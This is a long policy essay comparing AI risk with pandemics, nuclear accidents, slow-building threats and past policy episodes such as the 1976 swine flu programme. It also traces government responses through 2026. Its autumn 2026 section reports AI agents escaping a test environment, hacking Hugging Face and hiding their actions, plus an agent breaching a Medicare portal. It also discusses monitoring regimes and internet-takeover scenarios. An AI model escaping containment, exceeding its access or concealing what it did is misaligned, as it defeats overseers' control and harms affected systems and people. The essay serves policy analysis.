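Even a sudden AI disaster might change little. The writer David Chapman argued roughly that governments would go back to ignoring AI risk after a disaster, as they did with pandemics after Covid killed millions of people and did enormous economic damage. In a LessWrong post replying to this argument, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, lc (2022) pointed to nuclear power. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania has not been conclusively linked to any deaths, but according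 to lc it led to rules so strict that new American reactors stopped making economic sense.

lc explained the difference by blame. People see a pandemic as a natural event with some dull institutional failures around it, whereas a reactor accident has an owner. An AI disaster would have one too, and politicians would compete to condemn the company.

A commenter called Bucky suggested further reasons. The United States could prevent American meltdowns by itself, but one country can't prevent pandemics alone. Voters don't see the future growth lost to strict reactor rules, but they do see the public money spent on preparing for a pandemic. And the anti-nuclear movement was much larger than any movement for pandemic preparedness. The table applies some of these points to AI.

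| | Covid-19 | Three Mile Island | AI disaster traced to one company | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear starting date | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Somebody to blame | Disputed | The plant's owner | The company | Nobody in particular |
| One country can prevent a repeat at home | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Partly |
| Main cost of prevention | Public money | Dearer electricity | Slower AI progress | Slower AI progress |

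In this table, an AI disaster looks more like a reactor accident, provided people agree AI caused it. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city and experts disagreeing for a year about whether an AI system, hackers or an accident caused it. By the time the answer was fairly clear, the explosion would no longer be news. Bucky also expected small disasters to be more likely than large ones and doubted that a small one would lead to strong rules.

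Spending since 2020 supports much of Chapman's pessimism. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a pandemic preparedness plan of about $65 billion over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked Congress for more than $80 billion over five years. That December, Congress passed a preparedness law that created a White House pandemic office, but it did not provide that money. By 2025 the second Trump administration had left the office largely unstaffed, and that August the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had worked against Covid.

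International spending on pandemic preparation has also fallen far short. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that proper preparation required another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Governments set up a Pandemic Fund, which started with about $2 billion in total. The extra $10.5 billion a year was less than a thousandth of the more than $12 trillion that the International Monetary Fund expected Covid to cost the world economy.

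Governments have not entirely ignored pandemic risk since Covid. The European Union created a health emergency authority in 2021 and planned to give it €6 billion over six years. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but postponed its most disputed part, on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. Covid produced institutions and plans, as Downs would have expected, but much less lasting funding than the damage seemed to justify.

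The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made an existing decline in the American nuclear industry much worse. Utilities had already begun cancelling reactors because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast and construction costs were soaring. After the accident, regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. Countries also reacted differently to the same accidents. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, twelve years after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, while France kept generating most of its electricity from nuclear power.

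A commenter on lc's post raised what may be the most important limit, which is that nuclear accidents led to restrictions on power stations but not on weapons. The world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. An AI disaster could similarly lead to strict rules for products the public uses, while companies and armies kept developing more powerful systems in private. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, thought it equally plausible that a disaster would speed up dangerous AI development or slow it down.

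Covid and Three Mile Island suggest that a disaster can change policy fast when the culprit is obvious and a regulator has the power to act. They give little reason to expect a similar response to a harm with no specific date or culprit.

### Threats that built up slowly

Climate change, antimicrobial resistance and ozone depletion built up over decades, so they may be better comparisons for gradual AI harm than pandemics or war. Governments have treated the three very differently.

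| Threat | Priority it gained | Why | Likeness to gradual AI harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | High, and early enough | Few producers, possible substitutes, an alarming measurement | Weak |
| Climate change | Large sums, but emissions remain near record levels | Nearly everyone burns fossil fuels, and powerful industries sell them | Strong |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Strategies and targets, with modest budgets | Each use of an antibiotic may help a patient, and the damage is spread out | Strong |

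Governments successfully acted on one slow threat, the loss of ozone. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals. Nearly all production has since stopped, and the layer is recovering.

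The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in *Knowledge, Ignorance and the Popular Culture* (2000) that comparisons helped people understand the ozone hole. They knew about shields and deadly rays from films and games, so they could easily picture rays coming through a hole in a shield. Climate change had no equally simple picture. His explanation is plausible, but the ozone negotiators had other advantages. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals responsible, and they could expect to sell replacements. A handful of companies also make advanced AI, but they don't yet have a safe replacement that would earn them as much money.

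Climate change, a familiar problem, resembles gradual AI harm more closely, as Kasirzadeh's comparison with greenhouse gases suggests. It also shows how an issue can receive funding without being a high priority for the public. Only 1% of Americans named the environment in Gallup's July poll. The largest climate law in American history, passed in 2022, was called the Inflation Reduction Act, and its supporters promoted it partly as a way to create jobs and lower bills. Linking a slow danger to things voters already wanted got the law passed, but Congress still repealed much of it in 2025.

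Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria evolve to survive the drugs used against them, is probably the closest match to slow-building AI risk. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic usually helps the patient but makes the drug slightly less useful for everyone else. Similarly, a company that replaces a worker with AI may be making a sensible decision that slightly damages a system everyone depends on. Resistant infections already kill more than a million people a year, but the deaths happen one at a time and are usually attributed to some other illness.

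Antibiotic resistance also provides a precedent for the CAIS statement. In 2013 Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, said that the government should rank resistance alongside terrorism as a threat to the country. The government published a strategy that year, commissioned a major review in 2014 and put resistance on its national risk register in 2015. In 2022 the health service began paying drug companies a fixed yearly fee for two new antibiotics, so that they could profit without maximizing sales.

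Davies also had evidence, official standing and specific requests, so nobody can say how much her comparison with terrorism helped. Antimicrobial resistance was added to the official list of risks, which is roughly what the CAIS statement calls for with AI. But its funding remained tiny compared with counter-terrorism's, and in 2025 Britain decided to close the Fleming Fund, its main programme for tracking resistance in poorer countries.

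## What the comparisons have done in government

Sally Davies compared resistant infections with terrorism before the British government published its strategy, but that timing doesn't show that the comparison led to the strategy. Political scientists have the same difficulty working out whether comparisons influence decisions about war. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines why the United States sent an army to Vietnam in 1965, when officials constantly compared the conflict with earlier crises. Sceptics think leaders use such comparisons to justify decisions they have already made for other reasons. Khong argued that comparisons also help leaders decide.

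Khong considered the Korean War of 1950–53 the most influential comparison. An analogy can perform six tasks for a leader, and Korea performed all of them:

1. Defining the situation. Communist North Vietnam was attacking the South, as North Korea had attacked its neighbour.
2. Judging the stakes. If nobody resisted, communists would attack other countries.
3. Suggesting a remedy. The United States should send troops.
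4. Predicting whether the remedy will work. South Korea had survived.
5. Judging whether the remedy is right. Defending a victim of aggression is.
6. Warning of dangers. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border.

The warning about China is Khong's best evidence against the sceptics. President Johnson sent troops but refused to invade North Vietnam, and he limited the bombing. The memory of China's intervention in Korea explains this restraint, while a wish to look tough on communism would not. Officials also used the comparison in private papers and meetings, where voters would not hear it.

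Khong thought leaders often choose poor analogies because they pick a case that superficially resembles the present, then ignore evidence against it. Korea and Vietnam, for example, were both divided Asian countries with a communist north. George Ball, a senior State Department official, pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and that North Korea had openly sent an army across a border. He thought a better comparison was the French defeat by Vietnamese communists at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. His colleagues answered that France had been a colonial power with a divided public at home.

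The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* gives a less flattering explanation, that people who use historical analogies usually already want a particular outcome. Khong's private papers don't rule this out, since officials have to persuade their colleagues too. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May blamed haphazard uses of history for several policy disasters. They advised officials to list the similarities and differences between two cases before deciding what to do.

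A comparison is more likely to have influenced a decision about AI if it came before the decision, officials gave it as a reason, and nothing else explains the decision just as well. The form of the policy is also evidence, as it was in Vietnam. If ministers thought of AI as something like a nuclear weapon, their AI policy should look a bit like nuclear policy. Conclusions about AI are less certain than Khong's, because he had declassified documents, while governments have published little of what ministers said to each other about AI.

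### From the CAIS statement to Bletchley

The CAIS statement reached heads of government. Within days of its publication in May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, tried to reassure people who had seen reports that AI posed existential risks like pandemics or nuclear war. About a week after the statement, he announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September, and Sunak quoted it in October, shortly before the summit.

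Officials repeated the comparison as a reason to act, but governments had begun to act before the statement was published. Sunak's government had promised £100 million for a task force on advanced AI in April. On 24 May, six days before the statement, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021.

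Governments also had other reasons to act. ChatGPT was six months old and had made AI an everyday topic, and Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the danger. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology after leaving the European Union. In the United States, President Biden signed an order in October that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. An aide said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's worries.

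The resulting policies did not much resemble nuclear or pandemic policy either. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the danger together but did not agree to any inspections or limits. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Von der Leyen had quoted a sentence about pandemics and nuclear war, but she proposed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science.

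In the speech where he quoted the statement, Sunak also said that people need not lose sleep over extinction yet and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He repeated the comparison with pandemics without giving AI anything like the same priority. The statement probably made it easier to hold a summit on extreme risks instead of a topic such as copyright or bias, but there is little sign that it changed what governments were willing to give up.

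### The turn towards competition

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February, Vice President J.D. Vance said at a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute. The White House released its AI Action Plan in July. The plan compared AI development to the space race, and the copy Chiang reproduces on a personal website includes the sentence "The AI race is America's to win".

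Here officials repeatedly gave the comparison as a reason, and the policy partly matched it, with fewer rules and faster construction of data centres. But the talk of a "Sputnik moment" came too late to have caused the change in policy. Marc Andreessen used the phrase after Trump had revoked the order, and the Republican Party had promised in the summer of 2024 to revoke it. Trump called the DeepSeek release a "wake-up call", but according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, he also said that Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's efficiency. People had talked of an AI race for years by then, so the older language could have had some influence.

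In 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. That decision fits the comparison badly, since nobody in the 1960s proposed selling rocket engines to the Soviet Union. A government that disliked regulation and wanted American companies to grow would have made nearly all the same decisions, including that one, even without the comparison.

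Some safety measures remained after the turn. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, lists biosecurity, national security assessments and research into how models work alongside the removal of regulations. These measures address ways AI could help cause an attack, a kind of threat officials already knew how to classify. The plan did not address citizens slowly losing their influence.

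### Autumn 2026

The comparison with nuclear weapons was already old when AI returned to the top of the political news in September 2026, but the evidence about AI had changed since Elon Musk made the comparison in 2014. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that Musk, who runs xAI, referred his followers to his 2014 post, which said that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

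In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to complete their test, and they tried to hide what they had done. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Anthropic and Meta disclosed less serious incidents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

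Neither reason is a comparison with another threat. Amodei had similarly written in an earlier essay that what AI models could now do in cybersecurity made the risks undeniable. He signed the CAIS statement in 2023, yet he now writes that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. If he is right, governments that had accepted the ranking in 2023 would still have had trouble finding a useful response. But they could have started setting up laws and inspectorates, which takes years.

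On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax". Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he said a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed and that China would be the one to benefit from limits. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that Trump put AI doom in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia. Supporters who already believe that his opponents invented those things can use this comparison to conclude that AI risk is also invented and deserves no priority.

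Yet on 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

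In October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In December the White House gave the six companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, with minimum standards to follow by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). AI has therefore gained some priority within the American government, at least in that a senior official is responsible for it and has a timetable.

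### Incidents as a cause of policy

By this test, the incidents explain the accord better than any comparison does. They came first, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far. Under one provision, companies should make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino links this wording to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Khong looked for this sort of detail in Johnson's decisions, and a comparison with pandemics or nuclear war would not explain it.

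But the incidents can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in August, and Trump still called the danger a hoax in mid-September. In between, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of the leading companies asked for a slower pace. The combination of incident and warnings seems to have mattered, since warnings had achieved little with this administration when there was no incident, and the attack hadn't produced an accord by itself. Trump may also have wanted to reassure voters before the November elections, or to avoid stricter rules by getting the companies to police themselves. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

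The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). A week later he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) attributes the more intense debate about regulation to the resignation and to models breaking out of their test environments.

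In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the stricter rules that ministers began to plan. Ministers didn't need a comparison with a pandemic to see that a company should report such a breach sooner.

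Like laws to protect teenagers from chatbots, the accord mostly covers the kind of harm that prompted it. Companies monitor for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that don't follow human intentions. This monitoring is useful against a sudden loss of control, and it may give people some of the warnings that Christiano feared they would never get. But it does nothing about the tax scenario, because an economy could replace most of its workers with AI systems that pass every audit.

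### The United States and China

The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, also began to describe AI as a danger to humanity. In November 2026 its article *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The article's appeal to what models already do is closer to Amodei's argument than to the CAIS statement's.

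After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the dialogue began, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that recent incidents with rogue AI made the timing critical, though it expected no treaty. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. The American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement included this.

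The incident channel looks like the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, so its design may have come from the nuclear comparison. It may equally have come from computer security, since the United States and China agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015. Either way, the governments adopted a modest part of nuclear diplomacy and left out the limits and inspections.

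Limits would require each side to accept a loss. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slower pace that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China, or hold it back, to encourage a mutual deal. In the earlier payoff table, this threat would lower the reward for racing alone, but it may also lower the trust both sides need to slow down. NIPP, an American nuclear strategy think tank, thinks China would want to slow everyone else down while it catches up.

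### Where AI sits on official risk lists

Government risk lists come closest to the kind of ranking the CAIS statement proposed. Britain's National Risk Register of January 2025 covers acute risks, meaning emergencies that happen at a particular time, such as a pandemic, a flood or a terrorist attack. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks, which gradually wear down the economy, national security or people's way of life. The chronic risks include AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

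A British prime minister quoted a sentence that put AI beside pandemics, but less than two years later the government listed them in different documents, with AI in a list of chronic risks. The reasons are practical. Emergency planners work from a scenario, and for a pandemic they can estimate how many people will fall ill and how many hospital beds they will need. Nobody can write a scenario like that for a gradual loss of influence to AI. The list of chronic risks at least shows that the government recognises dangers with no starting date.

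The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 obliges councils, police forces and hospitals to assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them. The analysis of chronic risks created no equivalent duty, and each department continues with its own policies. A slow danger can therefore be on an official list without anyone having to prepare for it. Separating acute from chronic risks also splits Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which years of damage end in a cyberattack and a collapse. Planners would prepare for the cyberattack as an acute risk, while the damage that allowed it to cause a collapse would be on the chronic list.

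The US Congress grouped emerging technologies with pandemics and nuclear war five months before the Center for AI Safety's statement did. It did so in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of the yearly defence bill. The Act also names asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe changes to the climate. It requires the homeland security secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess these dangers and report to Congress every ten years. It also requires a plan for looking after civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test that plan, but it doesn't require anyone to make a catastrophe less likely.

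RAND's assessment of global catastrophic risk, published in October 2024, covered AI as one of six threats. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably continue to rise over the next decade. It treated AI partly as something that could make other dangers worse, for example by helping somebody develop a pathogen. Its estimates for AI were very uncertain.

The American law is poorly suited to slow threats. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of "events or incidents" that seriously harm civilisation, which leaves out a gradual loss of influence. Congress included only sudden changes to the climate, although most of the expected harm from climate change is gradual. The reports are also ten years apart, long enough for the length of tasks that AI can complete to double 17 times if it continued to double every seven months.

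### Borrowed institutions

Governments can also draw on these comparisons to design institutions. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 2010 to 2018.

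Robinson has made this case for years as a member of The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. She compared the arrival of AI to the start of the nuclear age in 1945. The group cited the CAIS statement as identifying AI as a risk "comparable to" pandemics and nuclear war, though the statement was about how much priority the risks deserve, not how alike they are. In May 2023, The Elders called for an international AI safety body. The leaders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the same month, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said in June that he favoured the idea. More than three years later, governments have not created such an agency.

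The table sets out the main models. Some suit slow dangers better than others.

| Model | What it does | What an AI version would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Accounts for uranium and plutonium and inspects nuclear sites | Track advanced chips and inspect large training runs | People can copy a trained model as a file |
| OPCW | Inspects chemical plants and has verified the destruction of declared weapons | Inspect private AI companies | Chemists can identify a nerve agent, but nobody has an agreed test for a dangerous model |
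| World Health Organization | Receives reports of outbreaks and coordinates the response | Receive reports of AI incidents and warn other countries | It depends on states to cooperate |
| IPCC | Reviews climate science for governments | Review evidence about AI | It has no power, and its major reports take years |
| Bank supervision | Places officials inside large banks | Place evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators need the power to stop something |

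The OPCW is probably a better model than the IAEA for checking companies, because the chemical industry is private and makes useful products from some of the same chemicals used in weapons. OPCW inspectors check the industry without closing it down. Inspection has limits, however. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but its forces later used chemical weapons again.

A health body would be most useful as a model for handling incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months. Countries could set a similar deadline for AI companies to report incidents, even if they disagree about whether AI is like a virus.

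Some specialists reject the weapons models. NIPP considers it a category error to treat AI, a general-purpose technology, as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and governments can cap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* also calls the history of arms control an inadequate model. It quotes Anthropic's admission that inspection systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build and that there isn't that much time for AI.

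Others think the experience is useful even if the technologies differ. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that governments use it to design checks that work when rivals distrust each other. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends avoiding worst-case thinking and preparing the technical work before a political opportunity appears. Starting early has a good precedent. Scientists began an international project on using seismometers to detect nuclear tests in 1976, and by the time governments signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, experts knew a lot about how to check it.

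The most demanding version is a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites arms control agreements as precedents. He proposes a ban on large-scale training, an international monitoring body, and penalties for countries that break the rules, up to the destruction of their infrastructure. He concedes that it may be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Scher takes the nuclear comparison more seriously than any government has, but his proposal mainly targets a decisive catastrophe, so a country could obey the treaty in full and still hand most of its economy over to existing AI systems.

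The institutions that governments have set up draw more on climate change and finance. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, similar to the IPCC, and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes a two-day session in Geneva in July 2026. Canada and France had proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018, so the idea is older than von der Leyen's speech. A panel is also much easier to agree on than an inspectorate, because it has no power to halt anyone's work.

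Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, and the White House accord's internal checks, outside auditors and board committee closely resemble the way banks control risk. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, and he told an interviewer that a technology stability board "makes sense". Kasirzadeh recommended financial regulation as the model for accumulative AI risks. Banking is a sensible source because financial danger also builds up over years of profit.

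The Federal Reserve's staff identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but they didn't make the bank fix them in time. An evaluator at an AI company who can only write reports might likewise find problems without getting them fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

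### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the assumption in most nuclear models that governments should stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that this kind of nonproliferation will probably fail, because the knowledge is widespread and any given capability becomes cheaper to build each year. Trying it could also do harm, because if only a few licensed companies may build advanced AI, much of society will depend on the same few systems, and a flaw in one will affect everybody at once.

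They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. Governments would fix insecure software, prepare for pandemics, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of AI incidents. Most of these measures are worth paying for even if fears about AI prove exaggerated. In their 2026 essay with Bommasani, they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

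Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose *n* organisations have a dangerous model, and each has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| | 20 organisations | 3 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defences (p = 5%) | 64% | 14% |
| Strong defences (p = 1%) | 18% | 3% |

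Limiting access to three organisations and strengthening defences help by similar amounts here, and doing both helps far more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't keep the number at three for long, but a delay of a few years would give governments time to build the defences.

Which of the two approaches people choose depends partly on the comparison they start from. Someone who thinks of nuclear weapons will want to keep AI in a few hands, whereas public health works largely by building resilience through clean water, vaccines and local clinics. The CAIS statement puts the pandemic and nuclear comparisons side by side, but they lead to rather different institutions.

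Resilience depends on people surviving a failure and doing better next time, which a permanent loss of control would prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this outcome speculative, so they give it less weight than Christiano or Amodei would.

Resilience suits the gradual danger better than an inspectorate does, because the threat is to ordinary institutions and inspectors couldn't find it in a data centre. But the measures would have to change, since patching software doesn't preserve citizens' bargaining power. A government that took the tax scenario seriously might keep people in jobs where they can refuse an order, such as policing, or spread the ownership of AI companies so that its revenue still came from many people. It would have to act early, while it still needed those people's taxes.

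## Trust, false alarms and the honest use of comparisons

A government that acts early will sometimes act on a danger that never arrives. In 1976 the United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against a new influenza virus, largely because the virus reminded officials of the 1918 pandemic.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

That January, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in him and three others. The health secretary who inherited the programme asked Neustadt and Fineberg to study what happened next, and they reconstructed it from official files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

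The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. It had passed from person to person, and people under 50 had no antibodies against it. When the CDC briefed the press a week later, it mentioned 1918, and NBC's evening news showed old photographs of people in masks.

But the resemblance didn't show how deadly the virus would be. Doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims in 1918, and swine flu had been mild when people last caught it in the 1920s. Neustadt and Fineberg report that by March investigators had found one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. Severity belonged to what Hesse calls the neutral analogy, the part that nobody had checked, and people judged it by what they remembered of 1918.

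David Sencer, the CDC's director, put the death toll of the 1918–19 flu pandemic near the top of his memo to the government and wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Most of his expert advisers privately estimated the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not debate these figures at their meeting. When the health secretary asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown.

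One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. The memo combined the decisions to make the vaccine and to give it, and set a two-week deadline for both, although only production depended on the supply of hens' eggs.

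President Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October. Neustadt and Fineberg report in their chapter *Starting and Stopping* that more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Only one more person, in Missouri, caught swine flu.

By then doctors had noticed that some vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. According to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?*, vaccinated adults were 9.5 times as likely to develop it as unvaccinated ones. Because the disease is rare, this meant about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all. The CDC gives the same rate. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and the new health secretary dismissed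 Sencer in February.

Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the decision thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and compared the virus with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which gave the 1918 death toll as its second fact.

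Some rough arithmetic supports them on the first point. The 1957 pandemic killed around 100,000 Americans. A 2% chance of a repeat means 2,000 expected deaths, and a vaccine that prevented half would save 1,000 lives on average. Neustadt and Fineberg put fatal side effects at about one per two million people, or roughly 100 deaths if all 213 million Americans were vaccinated. Stockpiling would have avoided nearly all of those deaths, but on these numbers it would have been better only if the delay lost less than about a tenth of the vaccine's benefit. Officials could therefore have made a respectable case for the programme with honest odds and a comparison with 1957, but they oversold it.

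### What a false alarm costs

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer risked the CDC's reputation without considering what it was worth. A television science reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now lost that standing. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the CDC of crying "wolf" when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine.

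However, Neustadt and Fineberg's evidence came mostly from officials, doctors and journalists. They thought the effect on the general public was small, and admitted that nobody had good information about it. The summary of *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg, says that public health credibility suffered, but gives no measurement.

Tornado warnings provide better data, because forecasters issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes of similar strength killed more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because fewer people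 took shelter.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) is more reassuring. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Most people didn't know the rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The two studies may disagree because people describe their own behaviour generously in surveys, whereas death records don't depend on memory. On balance, false alarms probably do some harm, but one or two don't make people ignore warnings.

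Giving the odds with a warning seems to help. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost improved both their compliance and their decisions. Someone who hears "a 10% chance of frost" expects no frost nine times out of ten, so a night without frost doesn't discredit the forecaster. Sencer's advisers had such numbers in mind in March 1976.

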